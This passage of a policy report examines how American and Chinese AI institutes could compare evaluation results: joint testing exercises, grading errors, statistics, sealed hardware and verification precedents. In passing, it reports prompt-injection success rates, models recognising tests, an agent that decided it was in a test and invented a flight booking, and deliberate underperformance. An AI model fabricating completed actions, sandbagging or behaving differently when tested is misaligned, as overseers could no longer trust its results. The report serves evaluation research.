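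Thresholds differ much more, and the differences do not divide neatly by bloc. The only firm pass marks in the table are Chinese, and they mostly concern what a chatbot may say. Shanghai AI Laboratory has set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but as a research institute it cannot make a company stop at them. Neither government has published a score at which a model would be too good at hacking to release.

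### Where both still meet

The longest-running shared forum is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It first met in Beijing in 2018 and has an American secretariat. Chinese and American delegates have both worked on its standards, which include a common vocabulary for AI (2022), guidance on risk management (2023) and a standard for how organisations manage AI (2023).

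These give the two countries some shared terms and procedures, but not yet a test for dangerous abilities. A company can earn a certificate under the 2023 management standard by showing sound processes, even if its model would help an attacker. SC 42 has also been drafting documents on testing AI systems. A typical ISO standard takes about three years to write, far longer than many AI benchmarks stay useful. The committee is therefore better placed to standardise how testers report results than which questions they ask.

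The United Nations offers a wider forum with less technical work. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's job is to summarise existing research each year, and it does not test models. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although the members include American and Chinese scientists, who serve as individuals.

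China has also proposed its own international body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. An action plan that China released at the same conference called for systems to test AI risks and for countries to share information about threats. These aims are close to those of the International Network and the AI incident channel, but the plan gave no methods. Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in AI and stay out of Beijing's framework.

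Such a demand would be especially awkward for Singapore, which belongs to the International Network and has made itself a meeting place for both blocs. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. It lists research problems and commits no government to anything, which made it easier for people from the United States and China to take part.

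Senior scientists have gone further in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to agree on red lines that each could verify.

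Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Its advisory panel includes nominees from about 30 countries, including China, and it gives officials in both blocs the same summary of the evidence. The scientists' red lines would be harder to use, because they describe forbidden behaviour but leave testers to choose the tests and decide what results would count as crossing a line.

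## Can an AI test give the same result in two countries?

The two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 were less than three points apart, which is close by the standards of AI testing. Competent institutes that gave the same model the same tasks have got scores that differed by 9 points and, in one case, by 23. Most of the evidence about why scores differ comes from joint exercises that members of the International Network have run since 2024.

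| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tasks and languages | Human and automated graders disagreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading in English; general knowledge in 14 languages | Not measured |
| Language exercise, early 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to about 700 prompts in each of ten languages | Over 5% of answers in six languages; 18.9% in Japanese |
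| Agent exercise, mid-2025: leaks and fraud | The same nine | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 15–36% of tasks with one grader, 23–41% with another |
| Agent exercise, mid-2025: cyberattacks | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two open models, unnamed | 119 capture-the-flag puzzles | Not measured |
| Singapore–Korea test, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three, unnamed | 12 office and customer-service scenarios | 0.7% and 4.4% of scoring criteria |

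The United States took part only in the pilot, though the cyberattack tests used CAISI's version of Cybench. China took part in none of them.

### Three scores for school mathematics

For the pilot, American, British and Singaporean experts met every week in October and November 2024. They chose old public tests because they wanted to study joint testing more than the model itself. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), all three teams ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in nearly the same way. Each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one.

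The teams shared their code and read one another's transcripts to find the cause. The differences came from the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and from limits on how much the model could write. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The three countries could not fix the reading test, SQuAD2.0, in the same way. It includes questions that the passage does not answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The Americans had asked the model to reason first and had spent longer refining their instructions, so the differences largely reflected how each country prompted the model. No country had made a mistake, and each score was fair given the effort put into prompting.

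The teams concluded that testers should report how scores vary with effort, and should discuss registering their methods before they start. The International Network's *Best Practice* guide of July 2026 now treats registering methods in advance as good practice.

### What changes in translation

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The nine participants tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

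A test item could be translated correctly and still not work in another country. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, noticed that one prompt about copyright violation concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The model therefore had no reason to refuse the request there.

The largest language gap came from prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. Japan's team found that they worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% and 23% of the time. Most such gaps seem to be real, because more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages across the exercise arose from the model giving a different answer. The rest arose because graders judged similar answers differently.

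Grading caused a separate problem. Singapore used a third language model to grade the answers, and people who knew each language then checked them. The automated grader erred most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable. The automated grader flagged 41 of these and no acceptable ones. People therefore rated about 80% of the model's answers acceptable, while the automated grader rated about 90% acceptable. Two institutes that both relied on this grader could get the same result and miss the same 40 unacceptable answers.

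The human graders in the language exercise could see the automated grade before they gave their own. In the next exercise, the organisers kept the automated grades on a separate sheet. They also used two automated graders instead of one, and asked people to record whether an answer was coherent as well as whether it was safe.

### Agents have more settings to disagree about

The next exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The Network published the first results in July 2025, at its meeting in Vancouver (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

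Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information. The participants had to translate about 1,000 software tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would then do no harm for reasons unrelated to safety.

Canada's team found that one model protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, by 8 percentage points. The team thinks the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. So a translated safety test may partly measure language skill.

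The two automated graders did worse on agents than the earlier grader had on chat answers, though the models and tasks were different. They were usually more lenient than human graders, but in Mandarin both were stricter. An institute therefore couldn't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, and an American–Chinese comparison would have to check its graders separately in each language.

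In the cyberattack half of the testing, Britain, the EU and Australia ran the same puzzles many times, changing one setting at a time. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, had the clearest effect. On one benchmark, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score by 39%. The other model's scores hardly changed, probably because its remaining settings already ruled out unlikely words.

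Other settings mattered less than the testers had expected:

- **Prompts.** Asking for more structured reasoning lowered average scores by up to 6 points, but the testers' statistical model found no significant effect.
- **Tools.** Scores fell only slightly when the testers removed either the command-line tools or the Python tool. The models found ways round the loss, such as running system commands from inside Python, but used many times more tokens.
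- **Token limits.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.

Extra tokens did little for the weaker models of 2025, because they tended to give up early or repeat themselves. UK AISI's tests showed that newer models can do much more with a larger token budget. A difference in settings that two institutes can safely ignore this year may therefore make their results differ next year.

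The testers also found faults in the puzzles. One prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before a full run, setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens help, and checking that every task can be solved.

### The same test, built twice

Singapore and South Korea then tried something closer to what two rival blocs might do. They agreed on 12 scenarios, three models, one automated grader and the scoring rules, but each built its own testing software. In one scenario, an agent had to email a meeting summary to another company without revealing that its employer was considering suing that company.

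*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each agent did everything correctly and safely. On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, one model did so in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore (58.3%) and 21 of 60 in Korea (35.0%). The two institutes disagreed about how often it did the task correctly but agreed about its safety, since it passed every safety criterion in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea.

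One model led on both correctness and safety in the Singapore institute's tests, but in the Korean institute's tests it led only on safety, and another model met more of the correctness criteria overall. Differences in the testing software could have contributed. Korea connected its agents to some live services where Singapore used imitations, the two set different limits on the length of a run, and their simulated customers talked to the agents through different mechanisms.

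Grading went much better than in the earlier exercises. The institutes had split the grading of each task into 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email contained an access key, and avoided broad ones about "sensitive information". When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the automated grader on 99.3% of the questions in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Agreement on whole runs was lower, at 91.7% in Singapore, because disagreement on one question can change the verdict on a run.

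### Leaked questions and suspicious models

The joint exercises did not measure how much leaked test items raise scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI estimated this effect by writing about 1,200 new problems in the style of the math benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the strongest models showed little difference. If one institute uses public items and another uses new ones, their results for the same model could differ by that much only because the model memorized the public items.

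A model can also cheat during a test by looking up the answers. The Network's guide advises testers to disable internet access unless a task needs it. This is sensible, but testers may block access that a task does need. In the cyberattack exercise, both models failed one puzzle in all ten attempts, apparently because their test computers could not reach a file on the web.

Models can also often tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

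It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several studies in which the effect varied in size and direction. In one of them, adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But in the Singapore–Korea exercise, an agent that could not open a flight-booking site decided it was in a "demo/test environment" and invented a reservation.

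Two institutes may get different results because one has built a more realistic test than the other. Li and colleagues' method can also estimate how easily models recognise a particular benchmark, so testers could publish that estimate beside the score. They would have to use the method carefully, because the questions that best reveal one model's awareness of being tested can work badly on another.

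### Do 62% and 55% agree?

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each run 500 tasks on the same model and get 62% and 55%. If each institute drew its tasks separately from a large pool, the standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of tasks solved and $n$ is the number of tasks. This gives about 2.2 percentage points for each institute. The normalised error, the metrologists' test of whether laboratories agree, is then:

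$$E_n = \frac{62 - 55}{2\sqrt{2.17^2 + 2.22^2}} \approx 1.13$$

The result is above 1, so the two scores do not agree. If each institute had used 300 tasks, the same percentages would have given 0.87, and the institutes could have reported agreement.

This calculation is wrong if both institutes used the same 500 tasks. Part of each standard error allows for the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks, which cancels out when the tasks are identical. The institutes should instead compare their results task by task, which statisticians call a paired analysis. Only the tasks on which they got different results contribute to the gap between their scores.

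Say the model solved 50 tasks only in the American test and 15 only in the Chinese one, and got the same result in both on the other 435. The difference is still 35 tasks, or 7 points. With $b$ for the 50 and $c$ for the 15, its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The normalised error is now 7 divided by 3.2, or about 2.2, so the disagreement is much clearer. Pairing can also reveal a disagreement that the simpler method misses. Scores of 59% and 55% on separate samples of 500 tasks give a normalised error of 0.64, which passes. If both tests used the same 500 tasks, with 30 passed only in the first test and 10 only in the second, the paired figure is 1.6, which fails.

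A paired analysis also gives the institutes a list of 65 tasks whose transcripts they should read first. Results on some of these tasks will differ only because a model can behave differently each time it is tested. On about half of the puzzles in one benchmark from the cyberattack exercise, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Each institute should therefore repeat its own test before blaming the other's method.

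Testers can pair their results only if they share them task by task, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges for other reasons. Many testers don't report enough even for the simpler calculation. Members of the International Network agree that uncertainty estimates are critical (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*), but only 16% of 445 reviewed papers on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

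Even a careful paired analysis leaves out the largest source of error, the choice of prompt. The British and American scores on the pilot's reading test had uncertainties of only 0.4 and 0.3. Taken as standard errors, these give a normalised error of about 9, far worse than anything in the temperature scale of 1968. The uncertainties covered chance, but not the effect of the prompt. Extra tasks would not have helped, because a better prompt raises the score across the whole test, much as a wrong correction for rock shifted every American estimate of a Soviet explosion.

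The institutes could add an allowance for elicitation to their uncertainties. The three reading scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and including that would lower the normalised error to 0.7. The results would then agree, but each institute would be reporting its score as correct only to within about 9 points either way, which is too imprecise to be much use to a government applying a threshold. It would be better to fix the method and keep the uncertainty small.

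### Stand-ins for the standard kilogram

A frozen open-weight model is the nearest thing AI testers have to a reference object. Both institutes could download the same file, check its digital fingerprint and run their tests on it before testing anything new. If their scores for the reference model differed, they would know that their methods were the cause. The reference vaccine from Bilthoven served the same purpose in the smallpox campaign.

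However, the same model file can behave differently in different places. The Network's guide warns that a model's abilities may differ materially between the companies that host it, for example because one stores the parameters less precisely to save money. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how a server groups requests. The institutes would need to agree on how to run the model as well as which file to use.

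Testing a reference model also reveals differences only in the settings that affect that model's scores. For one of the models in the cyberattack exercise, two institutes using different temperatures would have got similar scores and could have wrongly concluded that temperature was unimportant. It would be safer to use several reference models of different kinds, including at least one close to the current frontier.

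A shared test harness would remove many of the remaining differences. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are open to anyone, including Chinese laboratories. A common harness would probably have prevented the trouble with GSM8K in the pilot.

But if everyone uses the same software, everyone's results are exposed to the same bugs, much as laboratories shared the errors of the 1968 temperature scale. The Singapore–Korea exercise was useful because the institutes had built their software separately. A reasonable compromise is to use shared software for routine comparisons and occasionally repeat a test on independent software.

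Both institutes could hold the same set of secret test items to guard against leaks. This requires more trust than sharing software, because either institute could pass the items to companies in its own country. An institute can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but to test a closed model it normally has to send the items to the developer's servers, which exposes them. The institutes would have to replace some items after each use.

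### A test that wore out in eight months

AI tests stop being useful much sooner than a standard kilogram, which can serve for decades. Even if nobody leaks the answers, models improve until the test can no longer distinguish between them.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified, but 70.3% on the standard set-up.

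In March, two institutes could have used quite different methods on ARC-AGI-3 and both reported roughly zero. With the adapted set-up in November, both could have reported 100%. Their agreement would have been almost no evidence that their methods matched. A benchmark is useful for comparing laboratories only while models score in the middle of the range, when differences of method affect scores most. The two set-ups gave scores nearly 30 points apart for the same model.

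That gap was enough to change the ranking. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. That put it ahead of Astra when both used that set-up, but well behind if a reader compared it with Astra's 100%. An American and a Chinese institute could each choose the set-up that favoured its own country's model, without either reporting a false number.

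Testers could link an old benchmark to its replacement, as metrologists linked their temperature scales, by running both on the same group of frozen models. They would have to start before the best models reach the top of the old test, because a model that scores 100% on it could get any score on the new one.

Frozen models also become outdated, even though their parameters stay the same. Testing a model from 2024 can't show whether two institutes would agree about an agent that works for days. The institutes would have to keep adding newer reference models and run each one alongside its predecessor for a while.

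### Are these measurements at all?

Some critics think that trying to make scores agree is premature. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that temperature scales rest on physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, while safety benchmarks have no standard metrics. In its survey, 68% of benchmarks relied on single, isolated exchanges with a model, which is not how people use AI where safety matters most.

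*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and calls many benchmarks "largely useless". It argues that an AI benchmark, unlike a ruler, tries to measure an abstract idea indirectly. It cites the same review of 445 benchmarks, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. If nobody can define "reasoning" or "safety", two institutes that get the same score on a test of either may only have repeated the same meaningless procedure.

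One reply is that thermometers were once in a similar position. Scientists used them for about two centuries before Lord Kelvin defined thermodynamic temperature in 1848, and made progress by comparing instruments and keeping the ones that agreed. The comparison is a little too favorable to AI testing. Heat affects many materials in regular ways, which may not be true of what AI tests measure, and developers can train models to do well on tests.

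Testers can also check what a benchmark measures without first defining it perfectly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tries this on 56 benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark should tend to do well on others meant to measure the same ability, and results should differ more between benchmarks for different abilities. The method can expose a badly labelled test, but it needs detailed scores from many models. It also assumes that the benchmarks in a group share some real property, which the critics doubt.

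The critics' case is strongest for broad labels. If one institute calls a model "92% safe", another can repeat the test and get 92% without either knowing how the model will behave outside it. The objection is much weaker for a narrow claim, such as that a model broke into a particular simulated network in three attempts out of ten with a stated token budget. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and a second institute with the same network can repeat the test. It is still uncertain how well the simulation represents a real hospital or bank, but both institutes could study that without first agreeing on a definition of safety.

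## What can rivals test together without giving away secrets?

In the joint exercises, friendly countries found many of their errors by sharing code and reading one another's transcripts. American and Chinese institutes could learn as much that way, but each would show a rival its tests, its methods and perhaps its country's best models.

### What a joint test can leak

The most obvious thing a shared test could leak is dangerous knowledge. To check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more infectious, a tester has to know which steps amateurs get wrong. A good set of questions records those steps, so it is useful even without the answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a score to aim for.

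Joint testers would also learn a model's weaknesses. If they found a prompt that defeats an American model's safeguards, the Chinese institute would know how to misuse that model until its developer fixed the problem.

Some testing methods make models more capable, so institutes guard their elicitation techniques. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models.

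Finally, a rival could use a model's answers for distillation, the copying method US agencies accused Chinese firms of using. This leak is probably small for a model already on sale, because a few thousand test transcripts add little to what a paying customer can collect. Transcripts from an unreleased model, or from one whose developer hides its reasoning from customers, would help a rival more.

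### Bucknall and Siddiqui's ranking

Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 co-authors ask four questions about any proposed cooperation. Would it advance dangerous abilities everywhere? Would it help a rival in particular? Would it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid? And would it give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

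They apply these questions to four areas and judge two of them, verification research and protocols, easier for rivals to cooperate on. Verification research studies ways to check claims about an AI system, and it can be limited to claims the system's owner has already made. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, which mostly record what both sides already know. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

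Shared infrastructure and evaluations were judged harder. A shared computer can be used to train a dangerous model as well as test one, and joint testing may require access to a rival's models. But the risk depends heavily on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in testing whether models produce false or biased content, or in sharing test harnesses such as Inspect. They also say that rivals need not avoid the harder areas.

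The paper ranks risks without weighing benefits. None of its authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so a Chinese team might rank the risks differently. Verification also carries risks, since an inspector in a data centre may notice security flaws, and a rival that helped write the verification software could hide a way to cheat in it. The paper suggests developing such software in the open and paying people who find faults.

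Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, reaches a different view of evaluations because he does weigh the benefits. He considers sharing approaches to testing for dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could do. If a technique made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. The rule is sensible, but testers cannot yet measure "25% safer", so officials would be guessing at both numbers. Where technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan suggests the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

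In October 2026 he gave more specific examples at a Brookings event, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). They included testing for loss of control, testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and building sandboxes, which are sealed-off computers in which agents are tested. Sandboxes look like a particularly good subject, because strengthening one does not make the model inside it more capable. At the same event James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that governments lacked the data for arms control talks on AI and that he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His view fits the paper's preference for protocols.

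These arguments about the ranking are untested, since no American and Chinese government institutes have yet run a joint evaluation. Research contacts continue at the safer end of the ranking. China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

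Applying the paper's approach to the four leaks gives roughly this order, from safest to riskiest:

| What the two sides share | Dangerous test items | Model weaknesses | Methods that raise capability | Outputs for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and reporting formats | None | None | None | None |
| Results on the same open-weight model, using harmless items | None | Little, since anyone can study the model | Some, if they compare prompts | None |
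| Scores from each side's home tests of its own closed models | None, if the items are harmless | Some | Little | None |
| Scores from sealed tests on sealed models | None while the seal holds | Some | Little | None while the seal holds |
| Direct access to each other's closed models | Much, if the items are dangerous | Much | Much | Much |

### Tests that need no shared computer

In the simplest arrangement, the two institutes agree on the items and settings, test their own countries' models at home, and exchange only the results. To prevent last-minute changes to the numbers, each institute adds a long random number to its results file and runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short digital fingerprint. Nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint, but any change to the file would change the fingerprint. The institutes exchange fingerprints first, then the files.

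The fingerprint proves that a result did not change after a certain moment, but not that the result was true. An institute could test a weaker model than it named, train the model on the questions, or invent the score. From the exchange, an institute would mainly learn how the other side tests. Sheehan thinks this is worth having because a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Everything needed for home testing already exists in 2026.

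If both institutes test the same open-weight model, each can rerun the other's tests on an identical file to catch false results and check whether their methods agree. The model could serve as a shared reference, as a standard kilogram does for weighing. But the institutes learn nothing about closed models this way. They should also use only harmless questions, because a dangerous question reveals the same knowledge whichever model answers it.

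This method could also be used now, because American and Chinese institutes already download and test some of the same models. They would only have to agree on test items and settings and compare the results. Choosing one open-weight model from each country would help, so that both sides' products were under scrutiny.

### A neutral host

Testing closed models with secret items requires someone or something that both sides trust. One option is a laboratory in a third country. The model's owner would bring the model and the tester would bring the items, both encrypted. The host would decrypt them on a computer with no outside connection, run the test, release the agreed result and erase everything.

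If the host was honest and competent, the result would show that the stated test ran on the model the owner supplied, but not that this was the same model the owner sells or uses at home. The host would also hold a complete copy of the model and the tests, which would make it an attractive target for both countries' spies. The Dutch and Canadian laboratories that checked smallpox vaccine had an easier job, since nobody would have lost much if a sample had gone missing.

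No laboratory plays this role for American and Chinese frontier models in 2026. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (Tech Policy Press) proposes a related arrangement in which a neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test models against them before release. Agreement is difficult even between two American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

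### Sealed tests on sealed models

Secure hardware could do much of the host's work. A trusted execution environment is a sealed region inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts the region's memory, so even the person who runs the computer cannot read what is in it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works like this:

1. The sealed region starts up with published software and creates its own encryption keys. The chip then signs a statement of which software is running, using a secret key that its manufacturer controls.
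2. The model's owner and the tester each check that statement. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the sealed region can open them.
3. The sealed region runs the test and publishes one overall score, together with fingerprints of the model and the test. The chip signs all of these.
4. Anyone who later uses the model through a similar sealed region can check that its fingerprint matches that of the tested model.

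In the first step, the person checking also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this prevents someone from passing off an old statement as new.

The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small version of Meta's Llama-3.1, which the team had compressed to fit. It worked, but the sealed region handled only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. At that speed, one attempt at the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 completed, which has a limit of 100 million tokens, could take about 21 months. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

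Much of the delay came from running the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics chips with built-in sealing, such as Nvidia's H100, to cut the overhead to as little as five times. But at the time, those chips could not seal a model that ran across several of them, as the largest models do.

Trust in the hardware is a harder problem than speed. Both sides have to trust the company that made it, which in the prototype was Amazon, and a Chinese institute would have little reason to accept an American company's signature as proof. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the result it trusts. But the owner would then have to load its model into every system, and a security failure in any one of them could leak it. An American company would probably refuse to load its best model onto a Chinese chip.

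The seal also hides mistakes, because the sealed region releases only a total and nobody can read the transcripts to find faulty tasks or graders. Releasing results for each task would let the institutes compare them properly, but it would also reveal more about what the owner's model can and cannot do. An authentic low score could also come from a model that deliberately did badly.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expected minimal versions of sealed evaluation to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues still described the available verification methods as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing. Sealed hardware is therefore plausible for a trial with an old model, but a company should not yet entrust its most valuable model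 to it.

### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an AI evaluation, the model's owner would first publish a fingerprint of the model, then run the test and produce a mathematical proof that the answers came from the model with that fingerprint. The tester could check the proof without seeing the model's parameters or trusting any chip manufacturer.

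This would solve the problem of American hardware, but in the basic version the owner has to see the questions to run them. The proof also doesn't show whether the same model is in use elsewhere. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, which was already slow. It is still mainly a research subject for large models and is further from routine use than sealed hardware.

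### What warhead inspectors tried

Arms control researchers have worked for decades on a very similar problem, which is how the owner of an object awaiting dismantlement can prove to an inspector that it is a real nuclear warhead without revealing the design. Engineers faced a version of this problem in the Joint Verification Experiment.

Rivals can use an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The owner fears that it stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to show green. A sealed chip that releases only a score raises the same two fears.

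Physicists at Princeton found a way to avoid recording the secret. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses photographic film. The owner secretly prepares two films with the negative image of a warhead and seals them in boxes. The inspector has two objects to compare, one of them known to be genuine, and chooses at random which film goes behind each. Radiation passes through each object and adds a positive image to the negative. If the objects match, both films turn an even grey and show nothing of the warhead's design.

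An owner who wants to pass off a fake warhead has to prepare one film to match it. There is a 50% chance that the inspector will put that film behind the genuine warhead and expose the trick. After ten independent rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about one in 1,000. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of such a system in an experiment.

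The inspector still needs one warhead that is certainly real to use as a template. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every measurement of this kind depends on the template's authenticity. AI testers face the same difficulty in confirming that a sealed model is the one a company really uses. They may have a better answer, because each customer can verify the fingerprint of a model in daily use, as in the last step of Schnabl's design. That would not help with a secret model with no customers.

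A warhead inspection also needs to reveal only whether the warhead is genuine, whereas an AI test is more useful the more detail it gives. Someone who steals a model file has the complete product, but a stolen radiograph reveals only part of a warhead's design.

More recent warhead research partly addresses the lack of shared hardware. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a warhead-tracking prototype that combines hash functions, including a Russian standard called GOST, so that neither side has to rely only on the other's cryptography. American and Chinese institutes could combine their own countries' standards in the same way at almost no cost, which would secure the fingerprints but not the chips.

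### Licences and locations

US export controls generally do not cover published information, such as a public benchmark, so they would not stop most of the simpler exchanges. They matter more when testing requires advanced chips. In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, released a rule on remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been using American chips in data centres outside China without importing them, and BIS (2026) says the rule will prevent them from getting round existing restrictions this way.

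Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

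A laboratory that only ran tests would probably need far fewer chips than that. But the rule counts all the computing power that Chinese companies receive from a data centre and others linked to it, so it could cover a testing room inside a large commercial site. The rule refers to companies, so there is some doubt about whether it covers a Chinese government institute.

The rule also makes the obvious neutral locations less convenient, because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned users. A laboratory in China might be possible, as BIS has considered some exports there case by case since January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, one condition is that an independent tester in the United States checks the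 chips.

The November rule removed one legal obstacle, an export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Companies can still refuse to send their models abroad, and almost certainly would.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which was awkward timing for anyone hoping to build a joint laboratory. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting with AI chips still in dispute. BIS says that the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the rule. The Treasury, whose secretary announced the AI safety talks, is therefore also restricting China's access to computers.

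### What a joint laboratory would be for

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special verification hardware in data centres and a "mutually verified" data centre that could run computations without exposing private data. Bucknall and colleagues raise the idea of an international computing cluster for AI safety research, with countries sharing the costs as they do at CERN. Countries could also use the cluster to test verification tools.

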